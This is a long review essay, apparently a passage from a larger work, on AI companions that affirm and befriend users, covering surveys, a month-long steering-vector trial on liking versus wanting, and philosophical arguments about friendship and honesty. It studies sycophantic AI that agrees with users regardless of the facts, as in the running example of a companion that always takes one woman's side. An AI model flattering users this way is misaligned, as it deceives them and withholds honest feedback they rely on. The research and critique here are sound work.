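This fits the idea that an AI matters more to people with fewer alternatives, but the evidence is weak. Among the 583 people who mostly used one of five named companion apps, the effect of loneliness was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.083). It was much larger among the 83 people who used other products. The questions also overlapped. Feeling that the AI "really understands me as a person" counted towards dependence, while feeling accepted by it counted towards need satisfaction, so the two scores would have risen together anyway. Because people answered all the questions at one time, the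 survey can't show what caused what.

Most of these users weren't cut off from other people. About 45% saw family or friends face to face at least five days a week, and only 12% did so on no days. Some may still have been lonely, because loneliness is a gap between the company people have and the company they want. But in another survey, of 612 Chinese users, *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that the people most attached to their companions were less lonely than the rest. If loneliness drove attachment, you would expect the most attached users to be lonelier, unless their companions had made them less lonely.

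Neither survey compared affirming companions with other kinds. Ibrahim and colleagues did, and found that weak social ties didn't strengthen the effects of their affirming AI. People with plenty of friends seem to like affirmation too, so loneliness may do more to explain who uses a companion than who wants it to affirm them.

An experiment could separate the lack of alternatives from other motives. Researchers could give half of a group of lonely users a weekly phone call with a good listener, and after two months let everyone choose between an affirming AI, a neutral AI and no AI. If people use AI because they have nobody else, those who had the calls should choose no AI more often. If they use it because it is easier than talking to a person, the calls should make little difference. And if those who had the calls but still want an AI pick the affirming one as often as those who had no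 calls, a lack of company isn't the reason they prefer it.

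## Does the preference last with repeated use?

The preference partly lasts. In a month-long experiment, people at first found a friendly AI much more engaging than a cold one, but the gap shrank by more than half over 20 conversations. During the same month, they became sadder about the conversations ending. The researchers see this as a split between liking an AI and wanting it, though the sadness also has simpler explanations. In a separate experiment that tested affirmation itself, people continued to prefer the affirming AI for three weeks.

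### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how experiments on rats led them to give up the long-held assumption that the brain chemical dopamine produces the pleasure of rewards.

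Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so researchers can see what a rat likes without giving it a choice. Researchers studied rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions that matter most for reward. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, so they still liked sweetness but no longer wanted it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more.

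Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these results. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to anything they associate with the drug. Their wanting grows, even if their liking stays the same or declines. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they had pressed both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

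Wanting in this technical sense doesn't have to be conscious. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a warning that this is why researchers put the word in quotation marks. Wanting also differs from the distress of withdrawal, since people often relapse long after withdrawal is over. Both points matter for research on chatbots, which mostly relies on asking people how they feel. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might open ChatGPT every night out of something like wanting, even though its sympathy has begun to bore her, and a questionnaire might not reveal it.

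### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverged in people who talked to AI for a month. They studied *relationship-seeking* AI, which acts as if it wants a bond with the user. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. They used a steering vector to adjust this behaviour in small steps.

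As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in each of its layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers partway through:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector Kirk and colleagues add to the model. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 they add one full copy of the vector, and at −1 they subtract one. They found the vector using about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted it until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. If the woman wrote about the birthday lunch, the AI might tell her at λ = 1 that it had been worrying about her, and at λ = −1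 it might list some ways to settle a family dispute.

The researchers applied the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as they increased the vector's strength, and it stayed coherent. Users also couldn't easily undo the vector's effect. When simulated users asked for a different style, the strongly steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

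Similar vectors can also help monitor a model. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used vectors for six personality traits to show people how a chatbot's behaviour was changing during a conversation, so they could notice, for example, a drift towards sycophancy.

### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the last day. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated it each time. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment.

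The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100, and most are averages over the month, but the last two are from the end of the month. The figure for future companionship is also adjusted for people's answers at the start.

| Rating | Lead of the relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 5.4 |
| Likeable | 7.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2, no clear difference |
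| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.9 |

The relationship-seeking AI's lead in engagingness over the relationship-avoiding AI shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. With each conversation, the relationship-seeking AI's rating fell by 0.17 points and the relationship-avoiding AI's rose by 0.19.

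Kirk and colleagues describe the decline as habituation, the fading of a response as an experience is repeated, but habituation accounts for slightly less than half of it. The relationship-seeking AI's rating fell by only about three points out of 100, while people came to find the cold one more engaging. Questionnaire fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered both ratings.

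People found a friendliness dose of 0.5 the most appealing and liked the full dose less, perhaps because strong displays of emotion seem odd from a machine. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their AI at a dose of about 0.27, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly near the most appealing level. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable, so a drop in perceived usefulness doesn't explain why people lost interest.

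The novelty of personal conversations also wore off. At first, people found them 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but averaged over the month there was no clear difference. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

The relationship-seeking AI became less appealing, but participants grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness *separation distress* and use it as their main measure of wanting. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People who had discussed personal matters were also more inclined to do so, by 7.5 points.

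Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. They told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% of participants did it, and they had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 points compared with 36). How relationship-seeking the AI was made no reliable difference overall to whether people said goodbye, because many people with the coldest AI did so too. About 16% of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards, so a goodbye isn't always a sign of affection.

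Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues measured these with two scores, which combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection. Relationship-seeking slightly lifted people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

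### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages could hide different kinds of users, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each person, one for liking (engagingness and likeability) and one for separation distress.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and distress rose or fell together. Kirk and colleagues call the 13.8% "healthy satiation" and say the 23.0% showed signs of "dependency formation", because they seemed to want the AI more while liking it less.

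The 23% of people whose liking fell while their distress rose is a smaller share than chance would predict. Liking fell for 41.1% of people and distress rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.411 × 0.682) would show both. This suggests that liking and distress tended to move together. The classification also ignores the size of each change, so someone whose liking fell by a tiny amount counts the same as someone who had come to find the AI tedious.

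To compare the doses, Kirk and colleagues used the *number needed to harm*. In medicine, this is how many people must take a drug for one more of them to suffer a side effect than would have without it:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For relationship-seeking AI, the number was 23. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 25.1% of its users had the "dependency" profile, compared with 20.8% of users of the relationship-avoiding AI. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, or about one extra person with the profile for every 23 users (1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23). In a group of 23, about six users of the relationship-seeking AI would have the profile, compared with about five users of the relationship-avoiding AI, so the number doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent.

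The estimate is also very uncertain, because the result only just passes the usual test for statistical significance (one-sided p = 0.025). The true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly nine percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from about 12 to many thousands. The evidence is firmer for people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking AI. Compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, their number needed to harm was 11 (p = 0.002). But "harm" here means only a pattern in two sets of ratings, and nobody checked whether these people had trouble stopping.

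### Does the sadness show wanting?

Separation distress rose mainly in the final week. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that their conversations were finished "this week". The conversations resumed after the first three Fridays but ended on the fourth, so someone equally attached all month would probably have given a higher rating on the last Friday.

This affects the profiles too. Suppose someone rated their sadness 30, 30, 30 and then 40. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3 points a week, so this person would count as wanting the AI more and more, although their rating rose only at the end. If their liking also fell slightly, they would have the "dependency" profile.

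Everyone had a last Friday, so it can't by itself explain why the profile was more common with relationship-seeking AI. But that difference could come entirely from liking. The friendlier AI began with higher ratings and had further to fall, so more of its users would have the profile even if it had no effect on how their distress changed. Kirk and colleagues did find that distress rose faster at higher doses, though the effect was modest. Distress rose by about 2.5 points a week at the highest dose and 1.3 at the lowest, so people became sadder about losing even the coldest AI.

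Sadness at parting is also a doubtful measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge argue that distress and wanting are separate, and that addiction can persist without distress. You can be sad that a holiday is over without any urge to book another. The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting in the ordinary sense, and it did rise. A better test would be to count how often unpaid participants opened the chat when they could do so whenever they liked.

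Human relationships can show the same pattern. If you had coffee with a new colleague for ten minutes every weekday, by the fourth week you might find her less interesting but still be sorry if she changed jobs, and your depression and loneliness scores would probably be about the same as before. Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement normally fades in a healthy relationship, but point out that such relationships also bring growing understanding and other benefits, which they didn't find here. That is reasonable, but a month of short chats gives benefits little time to appear, and the trial had no human partners for comparison.

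The evidence that repetition itself causes attachment is weaker than the evidence about dose. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one session with the AI. They report that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rise from roughly 28% to 44%. But people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, and those willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have been fonder of AI to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) criticises some other long studies of chatbots for having no comparison group without AI. The single-session group partly fills that gap here, but only to the extent that the people in the two trials were alike.

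### Friendliness and affirmation over time

Relationship-seeking, like warmth of tone, is separate from affirmation, but the steering vector changed both relationship-seeking and affirmation. In tests of the model, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of doses. People may therefore have become used to the jokes, the displays of emotion or the agreement, and the trial can't separate these.

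The political conversations suggest that agreement was not the main attraction. In them, the AI always argued for the proposed policy, whatever the user thought, so it had less freedom to agree. Yet relationship-seeking added about as much to the AI's appeal there as in personal conversations. This is only weak evidence, because an AI can still flatter people while arguing with them.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it varied affirmation and kept the instructions on tone the same. People felt slightly more understood by the affirming and neutral AIs over time, with a steeper rise for the affirming one. Other ratings, such as mood, stayed flat or fell slightly. People continued to feel more understood by the affirming AI and to find it more helpful.

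So the pleasure didn't grow in either study, but feeling understood rose in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues and fell in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Memory can't explain the rise, since none of the AIs in the three-week study remembered earlier conversations. The topics may explain some of the difference. Everyone in the three-week study sought advice on personal matters, while half of the people in the other trial debated policy with an AI that had a fixed position. The questions also differed, as Kirk and colleagues' measure of understanding included feeling "connected" to the AI, which may fade faster than the sense that it follows what you are saying.

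The appeal of affirmation may also fade more slowly than that of friendliness. An AI's jokes and invented anecdotes soon become familiar, but each new problem a user brings gives it something new to affirm. This is speculative, and 12 conversations over three weeks may be too few for people to tire of being told they are right. No one in either trial chose between AIs at the end. Ibrahim and colleagues did offer people a choice, but after only three turns with each AI. Offering it after several weeks would show more directly whether the preference lasts.

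### Other evidence from 2026

Several newer studies followed people over time, but none repeats the steering experiment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each day they felt closer to it and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it had personal information about them. This looks like the opposite of habituation, but five days may cover only the period in which people warm to any chatbot. The researchers also told the AI not to heighten the emotion in conversations, after it did so in some pilot conversations, so it may have been closer to the cooler AIs that people in the month-long trial grew to like.

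*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a five-week experiment from 2024 in which 89 people used commercial chatbots for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal struggles and other emotional topics. Their attachment and satisfaction rose, but their self-reported dependence did not, although the group may have been too small to detect a modest increase. A year later, the researchers surveyed 114 of the original participants, including some who had used AI as usual during the experiment. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, fun or practical help, had more trouble controlling their use. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had this trouble when the experiment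 began.

The best evidence that demand grows with use comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This fits the finding that personal conversations raised interest in future AI companionship.

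In their shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. But judging by the reported group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI from the start. Most of the gap therefore appeared because talking to a stranger made people more likely to choose a human, while talking to the AI barely changed the overall share who chose AI.

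Researchers can easily miss people who stop using an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 answered again about a year later. If bored users were less likely to reply, the remaining group would look more devoted than the original one. Interviews in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) include some people whose use declined. One still felt attached but visited less often, comparing the AI to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Another had used a therapy chatbot daily for six months to make sense of social situations, then stopped because they no longer needed it. A third person's use grew, from asking for a cookie recipe to relying on several chatbots for emotional support.

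## What would make a relationship with an AI a good one?

Whether a relationship with an AI is good depends on what makes any relationship good. If quality is only a matter of how the user judges it, anyone who is content with an affirming companion has a good relationship with it. But quality might also depend on what the relationship does for the user, whether each side cares about the other, or whether the companion is honest. A companion that never disagrees can help its users, but it falls short on mutual care and usually on honesty.

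Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has talked to the same AI companion every evening for a year. It has taken her side about the birthday lunch, her boss and her plan to leave her job, and has never disagreed with her. She knows it is a computer program. She rates the relationship nine out of ten and wouldn't change anything about it, but she and her sister still aren't speaking.

### The user's own verdict

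Marriage researchers have had a similar dispute. In 1976, the sociologist Graham Spanier published a questionnaire that treated the quality of a marriage as a mixture of features. Its 32 questions covered how much a couple agreed on matters such as money and in-laws, how often they quarrelled, how much affection they showed, what they did together and how happy they were. The answers added up to a score between 0 and 151.

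Robert Norton argued in 1983 that marital quality should mean only the partners' overall evaluation, such as how strongly they agree that they have a good marriage. Frank Fincham and Thomas Bradbury took a similar view in 1987. If a quality score also counts how well couples communicate, a finding that couples who communicate well have better marriages is partly true by definition. Researchers can learn whether communication improves marriages only if they measure the two separately.

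Spanier's approach also rewards agreement. Up to 65 of his 151 points came from how much the couple agreed, so a companion that never disagreed would earn 43% of the maximum from agreement alone, ignoring the questions that make no sense for an AI, such as those about housework. A couple who argued about everything but adored each other would lose many of these points, though on Norton's view they could still have an excellent marriage.

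Fincham and Bradbury's advice is also useful for research on AI. If a good relationship must include some disagreement by definition, we can conclude that sycophantic companions make bad partners without any evidence. But Fincham and Bradbury were proposing a way to keep a concept clear for research. Their proposal doesn't imply that only the partners' ratings matter in a marriage.

The woman has a very good relationship, judging by her own rating. In a marriage, both people can be asked, and we would interpret a husband's nine out of ten differently if his wife gave the marriage a three. With an AI, the user's rating is normally the only one.

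Someone who trusts users' verdicts could still insist that users be informed. The woman might lower her rating of nine if she learned that the companion would have agreed with her sister too. This view leaves the decision with her but gives less weight to a rating based on a mistake. Informing users may not change many verdicts, since the warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested made people only slightly less willing to return. Reading the companion's reply to her sister would probably affect the woman more than a banner would.

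### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and once inside you wouldn't know that it wasn't real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. If how a life feels were all that mattered, they would have no reason to refuse, so he concluded that people also care about actually doing things, being a certain kind of person and being in touch with reality.

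The same argument applies to relationships. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) describe a vet who looks after animals very well, but only for the money, and who would just as readily harm them if that paid better. They ask readers to imagine learning that a good friend had always felt that way about them. The discovery wouldn't change how pleasant past evenings with the friend had been, but most people would think much less of the friendship, including the years before they found out.

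Critics reply that people refuse Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. About half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and most did when he told them that in real life they were prisoners. In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and who had enjoyed the machine more. A small majority chose the machine for him, although only about one in six would have plugged in themselves in Nozick's version.

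These results weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Attachment to the status quo seems to explain much of people's reluctance to plug in, and it may partly explain why some of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine. But if people cared only about experiences, almost everyone would have chosen the machine for the stranger, and nearly half did not.

Attachment to the status quo also makes the woman's contentment harder to interpret. After a year, the companion is part of her normal life, so if she refused to swap it for a franker one, she might just be reluctant to change. A fairer question, modelled on the one Weijers asked, would be which companion she would choose for a friend who had spent six months with each.

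The woman knows that she is talking to a program, unlike a person in Nozick's machine, who doesn't know that the experience is simulated. Smith and colleagues describe users who feel emotionally invested in a chatbot even though they know it can't truly care about them. She may still be making a narrower mistake, which is to take "you were right" as a judgement about what happened at the lunch, when the companion would have told her so whatever had happened.

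### What the relationship does for the user

A relationship could also be good because of what it does for people, whether or not they notice. Nearly four decades after the debate over marriage, Bradbury joined Smith and colleagues in reviewing research on relationships with chatbots. They first ask whether such a relationship can be close at all. They call a relationship close when two partners influence each other strongly and often, through many kinds of activity and over a long time.

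Chatbots easily meet some of these conditions. In one small survey that Smith and colleagues cite, Replika users spent an average of two to three hours a day with their chatbots. In another, 92 people with companion chatbots had been in those relationships for about six months. But nearly all of the activity is conversation, and the influence is lopsided. A user may change her habits on a chatbot's advice, but she can change little about the chatbot except what it says to her.

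Smith and colleagues then consider three things close relationships do for people: make them feel connected, support them and help them grow.

The evidence that AI companions can provide connection is fairly good, at least in the short term. In one experiment, 15 minutes with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes of online chat with a person. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close family member. The respondents had chosen to use Replika, so the comparison may partly reflect how little they were getting from their friends.

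Support can mean comfort, advice or practical help. Chatbots are often good at comforting people. Their advice can be good too, although they sometimes make things up. But they can't collect your parents from the airport or bring you food when you are ill.

Smith and colleagues explain growth using the self-expansion theory of psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron. People in close relationships grow by taking on some of their partner's interests and abilities, and by trying out new sides of themselves with someone who accepts them. Chatbots can help people try out new sides of themselves. Some users explore a sexual identity in private or practise social skills, and one who had been hesitant about many things reported, "I blossomed after I met my Replika." But a chatbot that adapts to its user has fewer new interests to offer. AutoPal, for example, becomes more extroverted when its user claims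 to be an extrovert. This may be why the excitement often fades. In one study, new Replika users talked to it for about 20 minutes on the first day but only about 10 minutes a day from the third day on.

Smith and colleagues conclude that chatbots can provide some of the benefits of close relationships but require almost nothing of their users. With other people, you have to negotiate, compromise and sometimes make sacrifices, which can be good for you. Giving support may even help people live longer. In 2025, Smith and colleagues also listed poor memory as one of chatbots' weaknesses, but they expected it to improve quickly.

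By this standard, the woman's year with her companion was a mixed success. She felt less alone, had comfort whenever she wanted it, and may have gained some confidence. But the companion's support for her plan to leave her job was worth little as advice, because the companion would have supported any plan she liked. It also never asked her to see the lunch from anyone else's point of view, and she had nobody to look after in return.

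Companies could try to fill that last gap by building companions that seem to need things. However, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to make users feel protective among the traits that could do harm, and quotes a Replika user who was distressed about what would happen to the AI if the user could no longer talk to it. Pretended needs may give users practice at caring for others, but can also make users feel guilty about neglecting something that may not need their care. It would probably be better for a companion to encourage its user to care for the people around her. For example, it could ask the woman how her father is, since his birthday was spoiled too.

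Whether the relationship is good also depends on what you compare it with. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's situation both with a world in which the user has no AI companion and with one in which the companion is more responsibly designed. The woman might be better off than she would have been with nobody to talk to, but worse off than with a companion that sometimes disagreed with her. A company that compares its users only with lonely people who have no companion would miss the second difference.

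No single relationship has to do everything, either. Someone can be a good tennis partner and no help in a crisis. The companion's weaknesses hardly matter if the woman has a husband who argues with her and friends who rely on her, but they matter much more if it has taken her sister's place. So the same conversations could be part of a good relationship for one user and a poor one for another, even if both gave the companion nine out of ten.

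### Whether each side cares about the other

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character. He thought friendship was complete only when it was based on character, with each friend wishing the other well for the other's own sake. He also observed that we praise a friend, who spends time with us for our good, and blame a flatterer, who does so for our pleasure. He took this as a sign that pleasure is not the only thing of value, or that some pleasures are better than others.

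Aristotle also distinguished people who flatter for gain from people who praise everything just to please. The woman's companion acts like someone eager to please, but the company that sells it may gain from every compliment. In *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, Arnet (2025) uses Aristotle's account to argue that a chatbot can be useful and pleasant but can't care about anyone. Arnet writes that a virtuous friend may tell you "that you are the problem".

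The obvious reason to deny that the woman and her companion are friends is that it doesn't care about her. Lott and Hasselberger accept this, but they argue that friendship also fails in the other direction, because she can't sensibly care about it in the way that a friend would. Their argument has four steps:

1. To be someone's friend, you must care about their good for their own sake.
2. It makes sense to care about something in this way only if it has a good of its own.
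3. AI companions, as they exist now, have no good of their own.
4. So nobody who understands what an AI companion is can be a friend to it.

They explain the idea of "a good of its own" by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car is in good condition when it does what people want cars to do, whereas a healthy camel is living well as a camel, whether or not anyone wants to ride it. It would be hard to understand someone who claimed to look after a car purely for the car's sake, with no interest in driving it, its looks or its history. Aristotle similarly thought it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, except in the sense of hoping that it will keep so that you can drink it.

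A user might object that she cares about the character she talks to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger respond with an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which plays a character in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the program would be broken, even though the character would seem much better off. They argue that the character is also a tool, because people designed it to serve their own purposes.

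This response is weaker than the rest of their argument. People have also bred dogs for company, but Lott and Hasselberger accept that we can be friends with animals, because animals have lives that can go well or badly for them. Whether we can be friends with an AI therefore depends on whether anything can be good or bad for the AI itself, not on whether it was made for a purpose. Anyone who thinks some AI systems have experiences or interests will reject the third step. Lott and Hasselberger limit their claim to the kinds of AI system that exist today.

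Several philosophers defend friendship with machines, and they relax different conditions:

- John Danaher, in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), argues that robots could be friends even in Aristotle's fullest sense. We can't look inside our human friends to check that they care, so we judge by how they behave, and he thinks we should judge robots in the same way. He adds that robots can fill other friendly roles even if this is wrong.
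- Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, argues that friendship comes in degrees, and that some degree of it is possible with robots now. It does require goodwill on both sides. According to Lott and Hasselberger, Ryland's evidence of a robot's goodwill is that its makers designed it to interact with people and not to harm them, which they think falls well short of caring.
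- Nancy Jecker accepts that robots don't like us back. In a 2021 paper, she proposes a new category, "e-friendship", which needs only a person's committed affection for a particular machine. Lott and Hasselberger reply that people can feel affection for a favourite car too.
- Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the traditional requirement that friends have the right feelings for each other.

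Danaher's argument gives little support to the woman's companion. It judges the companion by whether it behaves as a good friend would, and a good friend would have disagreed with her at some point in a year. Jecker's view is the most favourable, because it depends on what the woman feels and not on what the companion does. But for the same reason, it gives her no grounds for preferring an honest companion to a flattering one.

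A relationship can also be good without being a friendship. A client doesn't have to care about her therapist's happiness for therapy to go well, and many people get a great deal from a writer who has never heard of them. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* compares social robots with children's imaginary companions, and argues that lesser kinds of friendship can still help form a child's character. You could accept all four steps of Lott and Hasselberger's argument and still think the woman has a good relationship of another kind. They agree that companions can benefit people, but they expect the benefits to be limited, because people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved. If the companion is one of her many relationships, she can love others through the rest.

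### Whether the companion is honest

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026) as a commentary on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. By friction, she means experiences such as criticism, pushback and misunderstanding, which arise because people are never perfectly attuned to one another. She argues that friction deepens relationships and helps people develop moral understanding, and that an AI that always agrees takes this away, according to the Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*. She told Scientific American that we learn from friction even though it feels unpleasant, and that people who get distorted feedback become worse at dealing with others.

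The woman has had a year of pleasant evenings with her companion, but it has given her no idea of how her remark sounded to anyone else at the table. A friend who winced when she told the story would have shown her immediately. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments about AI companions, quotes a commenter who was glad to have a husband who disagreed and didn't want to "live in an echo chamber".

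Friction isn't always useful. *Synthetic resonance* proposes that it helps people grow only within a certain range:

minimum < friction < maximum

A conversation with too little friction doesn't challenge the user enough, and one with too much is likely to make the user resist. The limits presumably vary between people and from day to day. The woman might welcome a hard question on a quiet Sunday but close the app if it came an hour after the lunch.

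Friction is also different from honesty. A companion that objected to every tenth remark would provide friction, but its objections would be worth no more than automatic praise. An honest companion agrees when the user is right, disagrees when she is wrong and admits when it can't tell, as it often couldn't after hearing only one side of a family quarrel. A year without disagreement makes the woman's companion look dishonest, but its honesty depends on whether it would have disagreed if she had been wrong.

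This distinction helps with the main objection to requiring challenge, that some good relationships contain very little of it. A widow might spend her evenings telling a companion stories about her husband. She needs someone to listen and sympathise, and it would be unkind and pointless to question whether he was as funny as she remembers. If every good relationship had to include regular disagreement, hers would wrongly count as a bad one.

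But suppose she tells the companion that he died because she was too slow to call a doctor, or that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because there is no point any more. A good listener would disagree with her, even after months of only listening. A companion that would go along with her was already failing her during those months, though nothing in their conversations would have shown it. Honesty in this sense requires being ready to disagree, even if a good companion might rarely have to.

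Perry defends friction mostly for what it teaches people. If that is its only value, honesty matters only for its effects on the user and isn't a separate part of a relationship's quality. To see whether honesty matters in itself, suppose that the woman's sister has died. The woman can't apologise to her now, and hearing that her remark was unfair might hurt her without teaching her anything. Some people would still want a companion that wouldn't lie to them about it, just as some would refuse Nozick's machine however pleasant it was. Others would see nothing wrong with a comforting lie. But the companion may be able to comfort her without lying, for example by telling her that one angry sentence at a lunch was a very small part of a lifetime as sisters.

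## When is a satisfied user evidence of a good relationship?

A user's satisfaction is good evidence of a good relationship only if the user would probably have been less satisfied with a poor one. Affirmation can weaken this evidence, because a companion that affirms everyone can please users even when their relationships with it are poor. But even when users' ratings are weak evidence, outsiders aren't necessarily better judges, since users know a great deal about their own lives.

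### How much a rating should change your mind

Suppose you hear that someone is satisfied with an AI companion, and you want to know whether the relationship is good. Write S for "the user is satisfied" and Q for "the relationship is good". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(S|Q) ÷ P(S|not Q)

The prior odds are the odds you give that the relationship is good before you learn that the user is satisfied, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give afterwards. P(S|Q) is the chance that someone in a good relationship is satisfied, and P(S|not Q) is the chance that someone in a poor one is. Satisfaction is therefore evidence of quality to the degree that people in good relationships are more likely to be satisfied than people in poor ones.

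The table compares two companions using invented numbers. In both cases, you initially think there is a 50% chance that the relationship is good.

| | Companion that doesn't flatter | Companion that pleases everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of satisfaction in a good relationship | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of satisfaction in a poor relationship | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Satisfaction multiplies the odds by | 2 | 1.125 |
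| Chance that a satisfied user's relationship is good | 67% | 53% |
| Chance that a dissatisfied user's relationship is good | 25% | 33% |

If half of each companion's users have good relationships, 85% are satisfied with the companion that pleases users whether or not their relationships are good, compared with 60% for the other. But a user's satisfaction with the first companion is very weak evidence that the relationship is good. Affirmation can therefore raise satisfaction while making it less informative about relationship quality.

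Affirmation has more room to raise satisfaction in poor relationships, because people in good ones are mostly satisfied already. If it raised the chance of satisfaction in the same proportion for both, from 0.8 to 0.96 in good relationships and from 0.4 to 0.48 in poor ones, satisfaction would be as informative about relationship quality as before.

Complaints about the flattering companion are more informative than praise for it. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a user's relationship with it is good, learning that the user is satisfied raises that to 53%, while learning that the user is dissatisfied lowers it to 33%. A company with a very agreeable product should therefore pay more attention to complaints than to praise, even though it receives fewer of them.

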